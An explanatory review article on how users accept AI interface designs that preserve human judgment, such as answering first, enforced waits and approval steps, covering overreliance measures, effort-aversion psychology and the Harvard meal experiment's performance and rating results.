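# User acceptance of AI designs that preserve human judgment

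## What these designs ask of users and how acceptance is measured

Judgment-preserving designs are interfaces for AI tools that keep the user's own reasoning in a decision. Some collect the user's answer before they display the AI's. Others delay the AI's answer, require the user to give a reason, or stop until a person approves. Designers build them because people sometimes accept AI advice when it is wrong. These steps take time or thought that an ordinary interface would not require, and users may resent them, switch them off or hurry through them. Acceptance means what users say about such a design, whether they choose it, and how they carry out its steps.

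*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes a Harvard experiment in which online participants looked at a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had fewer and tasted similar. In one interface, the photograph appeared with the AI's answer, which listed the ingredients it had recognized and four possible swaps, each with an estimate of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavor. Participants could agree within seconds. In another interface, they had to choose an ingredient to remove and one to add from two menus before they saw the AI's answer, and they could then revise their choice.

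Suppose the AI misses the rice and proposes replacing the broccoli. In the first interface, that error reaches the final answer unless the person notices it. In the second, a person who has already picked out the rice has to resolve a disagreement with the AI.

### Counting overreliance

Overreliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in using both terms for what people do rather than how they feel. Someone may distrust a system and still follow it to save time, so a questionnaire about trust cannot replace a count of what people did.

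The simple count needs only the final answers and an answer key. Experimenters measure overreliance as the share of trials with a wrong AI answer in which the person's final answer matched the AI's, and underreliance as the share of trials with a right AI answer in which the person's final answer differed. If the AI is wrong and the person gives a different wrong answer, that is the person's own error and does not count as overreliance.

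A final answer that matches the AI's advice does not prove that the advice influenced it, since some people would have picked the broccoli without any help. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance from cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. A stricter count therefore records the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer, and keeps only the cases where the first answer differed from the advice. The table covers 24 meals for an invented user, with an AI that is right on 18 of them.

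| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Meals | Simple count | Stricter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | right | 3 | appropriate | correct self-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | 1 | overreliance | overreliance |
| wrong (same as the AI) | wrong | wrong | 2 | overreliance | left out |
| wrong | right | right | 8 | appropriate | correct AI reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | 2 | underreliance | underreliance |
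| right | right | right | 8 | appropriate | left out |

By the simple count, this user overrelied on three of the six meals the AI got wrong. By the stricter count, the user gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in one of four cases. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two summary measures. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that the person keeps after wrong advice, here 3/4. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that the person corrects after right advice, here 8/10. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for either, because this user was right on 19 of the 24 meals and somebody who accepted every suggestion unread would have been right on 18.

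The stricter count requires a first answer, which the show-at-once interface never collects. An experiment that compares that interface with the answer-first one therefore has to use the simple count or a separate group that works without AI. Collecting a first answer is also one of the interventions under study. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, and in 20 of them people answered before they saw the advice. Much of what researchers know about reliance thus comes from people who had already received that intervention.

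Both counts also score each acceptance by its outcome. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis from Microsoft by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, repeats an example against this, in which a person who is right 60% of the time defers to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, but the AI is wrong on this occasion. The count records this as overreliance, even though deferring was the sensible policy. This objection will apply more often as AI gets stronger.

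Overreliance is even harder to measure with chatbots, because a reply may be partly right, a question about a career has no correct answer to check against, and influence builds up over many turns. Ibrahim and colleagues propose other measures, such as how far the final text departs from the user's own draft and whether the user reached their goal. These are less precise than counting right and wrong answers, and most of the firm evidence about overreliance still comes from tasks like the meal task.

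### The designs

*Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024) defines frictions as "points of difficulty in users' experience with technology". In AI tools, the word covers any deliberate extra step, delay or limit in an interface. The term "cognitive forcing function" is narrower and means a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick acceptance and prompts analysis. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and rules that make a doctor consider another diagnosis before settling on one. Unlike a course on reasoning errors, which may improve a doctor's later decisions, a forcing function is applied during the decision about the current patient.

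Six designs recur in the research.

- Answering first is the second meal interface. In a chatbot version by Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, users draft a tentative reply to their own question, and the model then comments on the draft and adds to it.
- Waiting puts a pause before the AI's answer, thirty seconds in one version of the meal task, in the hope that the user forms a view in the meantime. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) files small, intentional slowdowns of this sort under "positive friction".
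- Asking for the suggestion hides the AI's answer behind a button. It is a light form of forcing: people who want the advice get it at once, and designers hope that they read more closely what they have requested.
- Giving a reason makes users put an argument into words, either for accepting or rejecting a suggestion or before the AI contributes text. In a writing tool by Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, text generation opens once the draft contains a position and an argument for it.
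- Reflecting places a question beside the output. Next to an AI's claim that technology stocks bring the highest returns, Passi and colleagues would have the user read: "In what situations might technology stocks not offer the highest returns on investment?"
- Approving an action applies to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as sending messages or making purchases. The agent prepares the action and a person has to consent before it goes ahead.

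Chen and Gero call friction productive when it directs effort toward the task, the user's own reasoning or the AI's output, and unproductive when the effort goes into managing the interface. They tried replies in randomly alternating capitals and replies with shaking text, but dropped both because the replies became too hard to read and use.

The designs also differ in how much evidence they leave of users' thinking. Researchers can read a first answer or a written reason, but a wait leaves only elapsed time and an approval leaves only a click. Su and colleagues build their tool on the distinction between waiting and engaging. Users can also produce written text without much thought. Chen and Gero required prompts of at least 20 words in one design, but found a length rule too easy to get around and added a check that rejects repeated text.

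### The theory behind the designs

The case for interrupting people rests largely on dual-process theory, a family of ideas in psychology. It holds that people make most decisions with fast, automatic rules of thumb and only occasionally reason slowly and deliberately, because doing so takes effort. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich defend the theory and describe fast processes as producing a default response, which stands unless slower reasoning intervenes.

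Buçinca and colleagues apply this to AI advice. Checking every suggestion is tiring, so users form a general impression of how good the AI is and follow or ignore it on that basis. A forcing function is meant to interrupt this habit for the case at hand. The habit can be reasonable, since experts rely on quick pattern recognition all the time, and following an AI that is usually right works well until it errs.

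This theory is a general model of thinking, and psychologists still dispute whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree. De Neys, in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking*, argues that no good evidence yet decides the matter, and *Old Wine in a New Bottle* describes a rival account in which both follow the same rules. The dispute probably matters little to designers, because the designs assume only that people can think more or less hard about a suggestion. It matters more in practice that the theory doesn't guarantee that a particular step will make people think harder. During a thirty-second wait, one person may compare rice with broccoli while another reads messages, and only a test of that interface can show which is more common.

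### Three measures of acceptance

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect. Buçinca and colleagues had participants rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements such as "I would like to use this system frequently", "I found this task difficult" and "The system was complex", and with a statement about trust in the AI's suggestions. Only the first comes close to measuring whether the person wants the design. The trust rating concerns the AI, not the added step, and a step that helps people notice the AI's errors might well lower that rating. Difficulty is even harder to interpret, because the design is supposed to produce mental effort.

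Acceptance can be measured by people's choices, such as which of two versions they pick or whether they leave an optional step switched on. Unlike a questionnaire answer, a choice has consequences for the person who makes it. But choices also depend on deadlines, default settings and what the job rewards, so they do not isolate people's opinion of the step.

The third measure is conduct in use, meaning whether people do the steps in earnest. Researchers can look at whether a first answer is a real attempt, whether a written reason refers to the case, or how long an approval screen stays open before the user clicks. These signs can mislead, because a two-second approval may come from a careless user or from an expert who saw at once that nothing was wrong.

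A user can accept a design by one measure and reject it by another. In an invented example, an insurance assessor's software has an optional setting under which she enters her own estimate of the damage before she sees the AI's. She rates it 5 out of 5 in a survey because she thinks it good practice, but on a Friday with forty claims waiting she turns it off and leaves it off. When her employer makes the step compulsory, she types a round number to get past it. Her colleague rates the same step 2 out of 5, never switched it on while it was optional, and complains about it at meetings. Now that he must do it, he studies the photographs and works out each estimate properly. Only she accepts the design by ratings, only he does by conduct, and neither does by choice.

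The central question is whether people perform better with one design but rate another more highly or choose it instead, a pattern called a performance–preference dissociation. To establish this, researchers need to measure performance and preference on the same designs. They also need to state which kind of preference they mean. People who say in a survey that they dislike a step may not switch it off, and records of people switching it off don't show how carefully they would have done it if it had been required.

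### Need for cognition

People also differ in need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Psychologists measure it with a questionnaire. The version reproduced in the Center of Inquiry's *The Need for Cognition Scale* includes the items "I would prefer complex to simple problems" and "Thinking is not my idea of fun". People rate each item from 1, "extremely uncharacteristic of me", to 5, "extremely characteristic of me". The second item is reverse-scored, so a 5 counts as a 1. A higher total means the person enjoys thinking more.

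The trait is easy to confuse with ability. Coelho, Hanel and Wolf (2018), in *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition*, report a correlation of only 0.26 between their six-item scale and a short test of reasoning, so the two share about 7% of their variation. Many people who reason well don't enjoy it, and some who enjoy it make mistakes. The length of the questionnaire also matters. The original had 34 items and the usual short form has 18, and Coelho and colleagues warn that some researchers' improvised shorter versions failed to reproduce established effects. Buçinca and colleagues used four items. With so few, chance has more influence on who is placed in the "high" and "low" groups, and a real difference between the groups is easier to miss.

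## Theory and laboratory studies of why people avoid mental effort

A need-for-cognition score is based on how people say they feel about thinking. To see how people act on those feelings, psychologists let them choose between more and less mental work for a similar reward, and most tend to choose less. This tendency, called effort aversion, is the usual explanation for why users dislike interfaces that make them think before accepting an AI's answer.

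Psychologists long assumed that people avoid mental effort, but did little to test it. *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2010) traces this assumption to the "law of less work", which the psychologist Clark Hull formulated in 1943 for physical effort. Later writers extended the law to thinking, but Kool and colleagues could find no direct experimental test of that extension.

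### Drifting towards the easier task

Researchers created the demand-selection task and gave it to 43 participants, who drew from either of two face-down decks of cards on a screen in each of 500 trials. Every card showed a colored digit. If the digit was blue, participants said whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. In one deck, the color matched the previous card's 90% of the time, so participants could usually keep applying the same rule. In the other, it matched only 10% of the time, so they usually had to switch rules. Nobody told them about this difference.

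On average, participants drew from the easier deck on 68% of trials, and 36 of the 43 drew from it more often than from the other. Most people still used both decks. In a second experiment with a different task, participants showed no preference during the first five-minute run but a strong one by the third.

Easier tasks usually also save time and produce fewer mistakes, so Kool and colleagues had to separate these motives from the wish to avoid effort. They told participants that the session would last an hour however fast they worked. Fourteen people made more mistakes on the easier deck but still chose it 80% of the time. Twelve people who said they had noticed no difference between the decks, even after the experimenters described it, chose the easier one 71% of the time.

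A further experiment tested whether people simply wanted to finish each small task sooner. In a computer game, players won by either filling or clearing a board of 88 squares. Sometimes the computer emptied a board the player had been filling, or filled one the player had been clearing. The quickest way to win was then to change goals, but that meant reversing what the two response keys were for. After such a jump, players pursued the slower goal 43% of the time. When they met similar boards at the start of a game and had no goal to abandon, they chose the slower one 34% of the time. They were thus willing to play longer to avoid a mental switch. In another group, which earned money for each finished game, the gap almost vanished (32% against 30%).

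Other laboratories have found the same preference for easier tasks. *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* reports that about 800 people chose the easier option 65% of the time. The strength of the preference depends on the tasks. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, participants avoided a judgment about numbers of objects on 87% of trials. But *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* found that people were largely indifferent between two similar levels of difficulty. A small extra step in an AI tool might therefore provoke little avoidance.

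### Putting a price on effort

Demand selection shows which task people prefer but not how strongly they prefer it. Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, measured the strength of the preference in money, using a method called effort discounting. Their participants first practiced the N-back, a memory task in which letters appear one at a time and the person reports whether each matches the letter N places earlier. The 1-back requires only comparing each letter with the previous one, while the 4-back requires holding four letters in mind and updating them with every new one. All levels take the same amount of time.

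Participants then chose which level to repeat for pay. The harder level always paid $2.00, while the 1-back started at $1.00. After each choice, pay for the 1-back fell if the participant had picked it and rose if they had picked the harder level. The first change was 50 cents, and each later change was half the one before. An invented participant might choose as follows.

| Choice | Pay for the 1-back | Pay for the 4-back | Participant picks |
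|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $2.00 | 1-back |
| 2 | $0.50 | $2.00 | 4-back |
| 3 | $0.75 | $2.00 | 4-back |
| 4 | $0.88 | $2.00 | 4-back |
| 5 | $0.94 | $2.00 | 4-back |
| 6 | $0.97 | $2.00 | 4-back |

The sixth choice raises the offer to $0.98, and the procedure stops. This person values the 1-back at $0.98 about as much as the 4-back at $2.00 and would give up $1.02 to avoid the harder task. The choices are made up, but $0.98 was the average for the 25 younger adults in the experiment. For the 25 older adults, aged 63 to 88, the average was $0.40, so they would have given up $1.60 on average.

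Participants actually repeated one of their chosen tasks, and their pay depended on keeping up their effort, not on accuracy, so fear of losing money through mistakes is an unlikely explanation. Participants also valued harder levels less even after Westbrook and colleagues controlled for accuracy and speed. Individuals ranged from people who took the easy task at every price to people who never took it. Those who discounted less tended to score higher on need for cognition, but discounting accounted for only about 10% of the variation in that score.

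A person's result on one of these tasks is not a general measure of laziness or diligence. David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024) note in *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* that different tests of effort-based choice correlate only weakly with one another. The methods establish that most people are averse to effort, but they cannot predict what a particular person will do with a particular AI tool.

### How effort feels

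People might avoid effort without finding it unpleasant, much as they take the shorter of two pleasant walks. David and colleagues therefore examined how effort feels, combining 170 studies, covering 358 tasks and 4,670 people, that used the NASA Task Load Index, a short questionnaire completed after a task. Its effort item is "How hard did you have to work to accomplish your level of performance?" Its frustration item measures how "insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed, and annoyed" the person was. The researchers converted both answers to a common scale of about 100 points.

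Each additional point of effort was associated with an average of 0.85 more points of frustration (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96). A task rated 20 points more effortful than another would thus typically be rated about 17 points more frustrating. The researchers tested whether 15 features of the tasks and participants might change this association, including education, work experience, feedback and freedom to decide how to do the task. Only geography made a clear difference. The association was weaker in studies from Asia than in those from Europe and North America, though still substantial. Overall, frustration averaged 34.6, well below the middle of the scale.

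Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, dispute the conclusion that mental effort is inherently unpleasant. They argue that the effort item measures how difficult a task is, not how intensely a person thinks, and that the studies may have left out thinking that people do on their own initiative. The first objection is serious because each data point in the meta-analysis is the average for a whole task. The analysis can therefore show that demanding tasks are more frustrating, but not that a person feels worse when thinking harder about the same task.

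The second objection matters less here because a required step in an AI tool is usually work that somebody else has set, and the meta-analysis mostly covers tasks of that kind. The wording of the frustration item is a bigger problem, because users who resent the work, feel stupid or worry about a deadline could all give the same answer.

Effort and discomfort can also vary separately. *Mental effort and discomfort* describes an experiment in which people rated their effort and discomfort during a demanding memory task. The two ratings were partly correlated, but only discomfort predicted whether people were willing to repeat the task. If that holds for AI tools, a designer could keep the thinking a step requires and still make the step more acceptable by removing other sources of discomfort.

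### When checking an AI is worth the effort

If thinking takes effort that people would rather avoid, accepting an AI's answer without reading it may be sensible. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of engaging with a task against those of relying on the AI, perhaps without being aware of it. On this view, overreliance is partly a choice and not simply a defect of human thinking.

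The idea fits into a short inequality. Let p be the probability that the AI's answer is wrong, q the probability that a check catches the error, S the loss from an uncaught error, and c the cost of checking in time and effort. Someone who accepts every answer loses p × S per answer on average. Someone who checks pays c each time and still loses p × (1 − q) × S through the errors that slip past. Checking is the better policy when

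p × q × S > c

Suppose an AI assistant copies appointments from emails into a calendar and gets 2% of them wrong. Comparing an entry with its email takes one minute and catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error takes 20 minutes to sort out. Each one-minute check therefore saves an average of only 0.02 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.32 minutes. A user with 1,000 appointments is right not to check them, although all 20 errors get through and count as overreliance. Checking would save time overall if the AI got more than 6.25% of entries wrong. It would also be worthwhile at the 2% error rate if the appointments were job interviews and an uncaught error were as bad as losing five hours, because each check would then save the equivalent of 4.8 minutes on average.

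The inequality does not account for people sometimes "correcting" an answer that was right. Suppose the calendar user spoils one correct entry in 50, and each mistake again loses 20 minutes. That adds an expected loss of 0.98 × 0.02 × 20 = 0.39 minutes per check, more than the 0.32 gained, so checking would make things worse even if it took no time or effort. With a very accurate AI, a check helps only if the person rarely changes correct answers.

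Two of the quantities, p and q, are hard for users to know. People who never check get little evidence about p, and they may learn about q only when a missed error causes trouble. Long runs of correct output can make the next check seem pointless, which may be how users of coding tools get into the habit of approving output automatically. The stake also depends on who bears it. If a clerk's unchecked error harms a customer, the clerk may reasonably skip a check that the customer would want.

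Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, expects acceptance to depend on the stakes. In *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), he suggests that professionals in medicine or law may tolerate friction, while consumers usually abandon systems that demand thought. The article includes no measurements to support this claim.

The cost-benefit account also explains how a design could improve decisions and still annoy people. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that cognitive forcing functions work by making it harder to rely on the AI. If the calendar tool imposed a one-minute wait before each entry, the user might as well read the email during the wait. The user would catch more errors but spend a minute to save 20 seconds. If the tool instead displayed the relevant sentence of the email beside the entry, so that a check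 took five seconds, checking would save more time than it took. A performance–preference dissociation should therefore appear when a design makes accepting the AI's output harder, and be weaker or absent when it makes checking easier.

### Mazes, explanations and rewards

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 online participants. Each participant saw a maze with four possible exits and an AI's suggestion of the right one. The AI was correct 80% of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation, a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, that path ran through a wall.

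The first study varied the size of the maze. When people saw only the AI's suggestion, they overrelied on it more in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in easy ones (10 by 10). Highlighting the path reduced overreliance in hard mazes (50 by 50) but made no clear difference in the other two sizes. This largely fits the account, because following a highlighted path saves little work in an easy maze and a lot in a hard one, although the researchers had also predicted a benefit in medium mazes.

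In the second study, some participants read the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") and had to trace it themselves. They overrelied more than those who saw it highlighted, and in an exploratory analysis they overrelied no less than people given no explanation. In a small third study, the path turned blue once it had crossed a wall, which made errors almost impossible to miss. None of the 15 people in that condition accepted a wrong answer.

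These results alone don't prove that people were weighing the effort of checking. The blue path made checking easier (lower c), but it also made the error more visible (higher q), so someone who never weighed anything might still have noticed it. The fourth study is better evidence of a choice. Its 114 participants earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They overrelied less when the reward was higher, even though the money did not make errors easier to see.

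The fifth study adapted effort discounting by having 76 participants choose between mazes with only a suggestion, for 100 credits, and mazes that also had an explanation, for fewer credits. On medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits for highlighted paths than for written directions. The format they valued more had also produced less overreliance in the second study. The sums were tiny, since 100 credits on these mazes were worth ten cents.

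The maze task favored explanations because a path through a wall proves that the answer is wrong, whereas an AI's reasons for a diagnosis or an investment rarely contain such an obvious mistake. The stakes were also low, and some participants enjoyed the task. The studies show that people respond to how much effort checking takes, but how strongly they would respond in a hospital or an office is unknown.

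### When people seek effort

People avoid effort, but they also seek it out and value what it produces, as when they pay to do crosswords or spend their evenings on chess. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola named this the effort paradox in 2018.

Some laboratory participants also choose effort when they don't have to. *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models* describes a number-sorting experiment in which a quarter of participants kept choosing effort when it brought no extra money. Some found the sorting interesting, some wanted to stay in practice, and some did not want to sit and wait for the next trial. The last reason suggests that AI tools that impose an idle wait may irritate people who would happily have spent the time thinking. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, most people strongly preferred the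 easy task, but a minority sometimes took the hard one, especially when the reward for it rose.

Effort can also raise the value of its result. *A computational account of why more valuable goals seem to require more effortful actions* cites many reports of people valuing an outcome more after working for it, perhaps because they want to justify the work. Erik Bijleveld, who worked on the 2024 meta-analysis, writes in a Radboud University article that generative AI may spare people unpleasant work but also leave them with results that mean less to them. This added value may depend on who benefits. In *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self*, people valued effort afterwards when they had worked for their own reward, but still saw it as a drawback when the reward went to someone else. Much checking of AI output protects patients, customers or colleagues, so the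 checker may not come to value the effort.

Kool and colleagues see no contradiction between disliking mental effort and choosing to do crosswords. They compare the crossword solver to a weight lifter, who finds the lifting hard but gets something from it that outweighs the strain. To keep this account from explaining any behavior at all, they predict that people should choose the easier task when the other rewards are equal. Their experiments support this prediction for groups of participants. David and colleagues likewise suggest that people enjoy chess despite the effort rather than because of it.

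Effort may also feel different when people choose to make it. *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* compared the effort that a task required with the effort that people felt they had freely given. Required effort was associated with unpleasant feelings and freely given effort with pleasant ones. On the weight-lifter view, a demanding step needs a benefit large enough to justify the effort. If choice itself changes the feeling, users should accept the same step with the same benefit more readily when they have switched it on themselves.

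### Other reasons to dislike a required step

The simplest alternative explanation for why people avoid mentally demanding tasks is that they want to save time. Kool and colleagues and Westbrook and colleagues designed their experiments so that choosing the easier task did not let participants finish sooner. Participants still avoided effort, but these results do not show whether effort or time matters more at work, where a thirty-second wait on each of 100 cases adds 50 minutes to the day.

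Reactance, a term the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in the 1960s, is the urge to restore a freedom that somebody has taken away or threatened. A user who could accept suggestions with one click last week may resent a compulsory explanation box this week, even if filling it in takes almost no effort. The pleasant feelings that go with freely given effort support this account indirectly. The meta-analysis by David and colleagues doesn't count against it, because they didn't compare people who had chosen a task with people who had to do it. They compared tasks that gave people more or less room for their own decisions, such as a choice of route in a driving simulator.

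Users may also take a required step as criticism. The prompt "Why do you agree?" can imply that the user has not thought about it, which an experienced professional may take as doubt about their competence. Effort itself can have a similar effect. *Cognitive Load and Challenges in Self-regulation* reports that learners often take effort as a sign that they are learning little. This effect remains a hypothesis for AI tools, but a questionnaire that measures insecurity and annoyance together could easily miss it.

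The accounts predict objections in different circumstances.

| Reason for dislike | Objections should be strongest when | Objections should weaken when |
|---|---|---|
| Mental effort | the step demands more thought, whoever imposed it | checking becomes easier, or a good answer brings a larger reward |
| Lost time | the step takes longer, even if it needs no thought | the step is quick, or users can do other work meanwhile |
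| Reactance | the step is compulsory and replaces a freedom users had | users can skip the step or have chosen it |
| Feeling judged | the step singles out the user's ability, above all an expert's | everyone has the same step, or it presents the AI as the thing in doubt |

These explanations also predict different responses to a required step. People who want to save effort should do the easiest version the system accepts, such as giving a one-word reason. Those who want to save time should rush, or turn to another task during a wait. Reactance could lead someone to take ten minutes to disable a prompt that takes five seconds to answer. A wish to save effort would not explain that unless the prompt appeared very often. A person who feels judged might do the step properly and complain about it. If effort is also rewarding in itself, ratings should improve once users have finished work they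 regard as their own, and a mid-task questionnaire would miss the improvement.

Few real designs separate these causes. Requiring users to answer before they see the AI's suggestion takes thought and time, prevents them from accepting the suggestion at once, and may seem like a test. A fair comparison would change one of these factors at a time. For example, a study could compare thirty seconds of waiting with thirty seconds of thinking, or require a step for one group and make it optional for another. Without such comparisons, researchers can't tell from a low rating whether users dislike the thinking or something else about the design.

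## Decision experiments that measure both performance and ratings

The claim that people make better decisions with AI tools they like less comes mainly from the Harvard meal experiment. Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 US adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analyzed results from 199. Most of the others had repeatedly chosen to remove ingredients that were not on the plate.

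### The meal experiment

Each participant worked through two blocks of 13 meals, each with a different interface. The first meal in each block was practice. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could decide how often it erred. It was right on nine of the other twelve meals and wrong on three. When it was wrong, it failed to recognize the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and proposed replacing the one with the next most, which had few. A careful reader could notice that the main source of carbohydrates was missing from the AI's list of ingredients.

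The researchers compared six interfaces. One showed only the photograph and the two menus, with no AI. Two showed the AI's answer immediately, and one of them also gave the AI's confidence as a percentage when it was low. The other three used cognitive forcing, so participants saw the AI's answer only after asking for it, giving their own answer, or waiting 30 seconds.

Each participant saw two designs, drawn at random from these six and three exploratory ones that the paper does not report, and rated each design after finishing its block. The table gives the averages by type of design, adjusted for differences between participants.

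| Measure | No AI | AI's answer at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of right choices of what to remove, all meals | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| The same, only meals where the AI was wrong | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trust in the AI's suggestions (1–5) | not asked | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| "I found this task difficult" (1–5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
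| "The system was complex" (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Wrong advice made people much less accurate. When the AI was wrong about a meal, people working alone found the right ingredient about half the time. People who saw the AI's answer at once found it 8% of the time, slightly less often than if they had picked at random from a menu of ten. Forcing raised this to 27%, recovering a little under half of the lost accuracy. It also reduced the share of wrong AI answers that people followed from 64% to 48%.

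Forcing made no difference to performance over all the meals, although the researchers had predicted an improvement. The benefit was also smaller on a stricter measure, which required participants to pick the best replacement as well. On that measure, when the advice was wrong, participants were right on 9% of meals with forcing and 3% without it, and overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

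### How much people disliked forcing

The paper's abstract reports a trade-off in which the designs that reduced overreliance most got the least favorable ratings. Others have since described this trade-off more strongly. Communications of the ACM reported that participants disliked the interventions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in a study of AI writing plans, write that people often found the most effective interventions frustrating, although the meal experiment had no question about frustration.

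On average, the forcing designs scored only 0.16 points lower on the statement about frequent use than the designs that gave the AI's answer at once. Neither this gap nor the gap in trust is statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced them. The margins of error allow for anything from no gap to one of about 0.4 points, so the results do not prove that people liked the designs equally. The forcing designs' average rating for frequent use, 3.62, was still above the middle of the scale, so the average participant leaned towards wanting to use them.

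People also didn't find the task more difficult with forcing. The only clear difference between the two kinds of AI design was that participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. The interface without AI was the least popular by a wide margin, and people found it the hardest. They seem to have minded having no help much more than having to do something before getting help.

The case for a trade-off therefore rests on correlations between ratings and performance. On meals where the AI was wrong, higher performance was correlated with lower trust and less desire to use the system. Identifying the right ingredient on those meals was also correlated with rating the task as harder.

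These correlations could arise even if the design had no effect on ratings. For example, if two people use the same interface, one might notice three times that the AI has overlooked the main ingredient and give it a 2 for trust, while the other notices nothing and gives it a 5. The more accurate person would then report less trust. Participants gave their ratings after the block, so some low scores may be fair judgments of an AI that had just made three mistakes, rather than complaints about a button or a wait.

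The experiment's three forcing designs did not differ reliably from one another in performance or in ratings. If there were a real trade-off between designs, the stricter ones should also have worked better and pleased people less. When the researchers split the sample by need for cognition, the drop in preference was significant only in the high-scoring half. For the sample as a whole, the experiment is good evidence that forcing reduces overreliance but weak evidence that people dislike it.

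### Is the dislike reasonable?

If a design adds a step and people end up with no more right answers than before, they have a sensible reason to prefer the design without it. Vasconcelos and colleagues point to the source of the problem when they note that forcing also reduced reliance on correct predictions. The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much people lost this way. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so overall accuracy is one quarter of the accuracy on those meals plus three quarters of the accuracy on the rest. Solving for the meals where the AI was right gives

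AI's answer at once: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 = 0.72

cognitive forcing: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 = 0.67

Forcing thus gained 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. Since the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the gain and the loss nearly cancel out. With a more accurate AI, the loss would be larger than the gain. If e is the share of cases the AI gets wrong, forcing produces more right answers only when

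0.19 × e > 0.05 × (1 − e)

which is true when e is above about 0.21, or roughly one case in five. The next table applies the same figures to other error rates.

| AI's error rate | Right choices per 1,000 meals, AI's answer at once | Right choices per 1,000 meals, cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 688 | 650 |
| 10% | 656 | 630 |
| 21% | 586 | 586 |
| 25% | 560 | 570 |
| 40% | 464 | 510 |

This calculation is only illustrative because it combines adjusted averages with sizable margins of error. If forcing were really 4 points better over all meals instead of 1, the break-even error rate would be about 5%. If it were 2 points worse, the rate would be about 32%. Under the stricter measure, which counts both choices, the break-even rate is about 44%. The calculation also assumes that people would treat a more accurate AI as they treated this one, but they would probably come to rely on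 it more.

Still, a user whose AI errs on one case in twenty could fairly object that the extra step takes time and makes the results slightly worse. A low rating from that user would be an accurate assessment of the design rather than a sign of laziness.

The table counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes do far more harm than others. Suppose a pharmacy's software declares combinations of drugs safe and is wrong 5% of the time. A pharmacist who accepts a wrong all-clear may injure a patient, while one who doubts a correct all-clear makes an unnecessary phone call. With the rates from the meal task, forcing would prevent 9.5 accepted errors per 1,000 prescriptions and cause 47.5 unnecessary calls. An accepted error is obviously more than five times as bad as an unnecessary call, so forcing would be worthwhile. At an error rate of 2%, an accepted error would have to be more than 13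 times as bad, which it surely is. Pharmacists will not behave exactly like the online workers in the meal task, but whether forcing is worthwhile depends on the harm from each kind of mistake as well as on the AI's accuracy.

This reply justifies the step, but the user's dislike of it can still be reasonable, because the pharmacist makes the calls and the patient benefits. The reply also doesn't support forcing in tasks where both kinds of mistake are about equally bad, such as choosing an ingredient for dinner.

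Designers could also apply forcing selectively. Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving the most effective steps for the small fraction of cases where a model predicts that those steps would substantially improve the decision. For example, an AI might be wrong on 5% of all cases but on 40% of those it marks as uncertain. By the figures above, forcing would improve results on the uncertain cases and worsen them on the others. Selective forcing would therefore need an AI that can predict its own errors fairly well.

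### Less overreliance or just less reliance?

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje et al., 2026) compared ways of presenting AI advice to people matching faces. Delaying the advice and showing it selectively could reduce overreliance, but, as in earlier experiments, people also disregarded correct advice more often.

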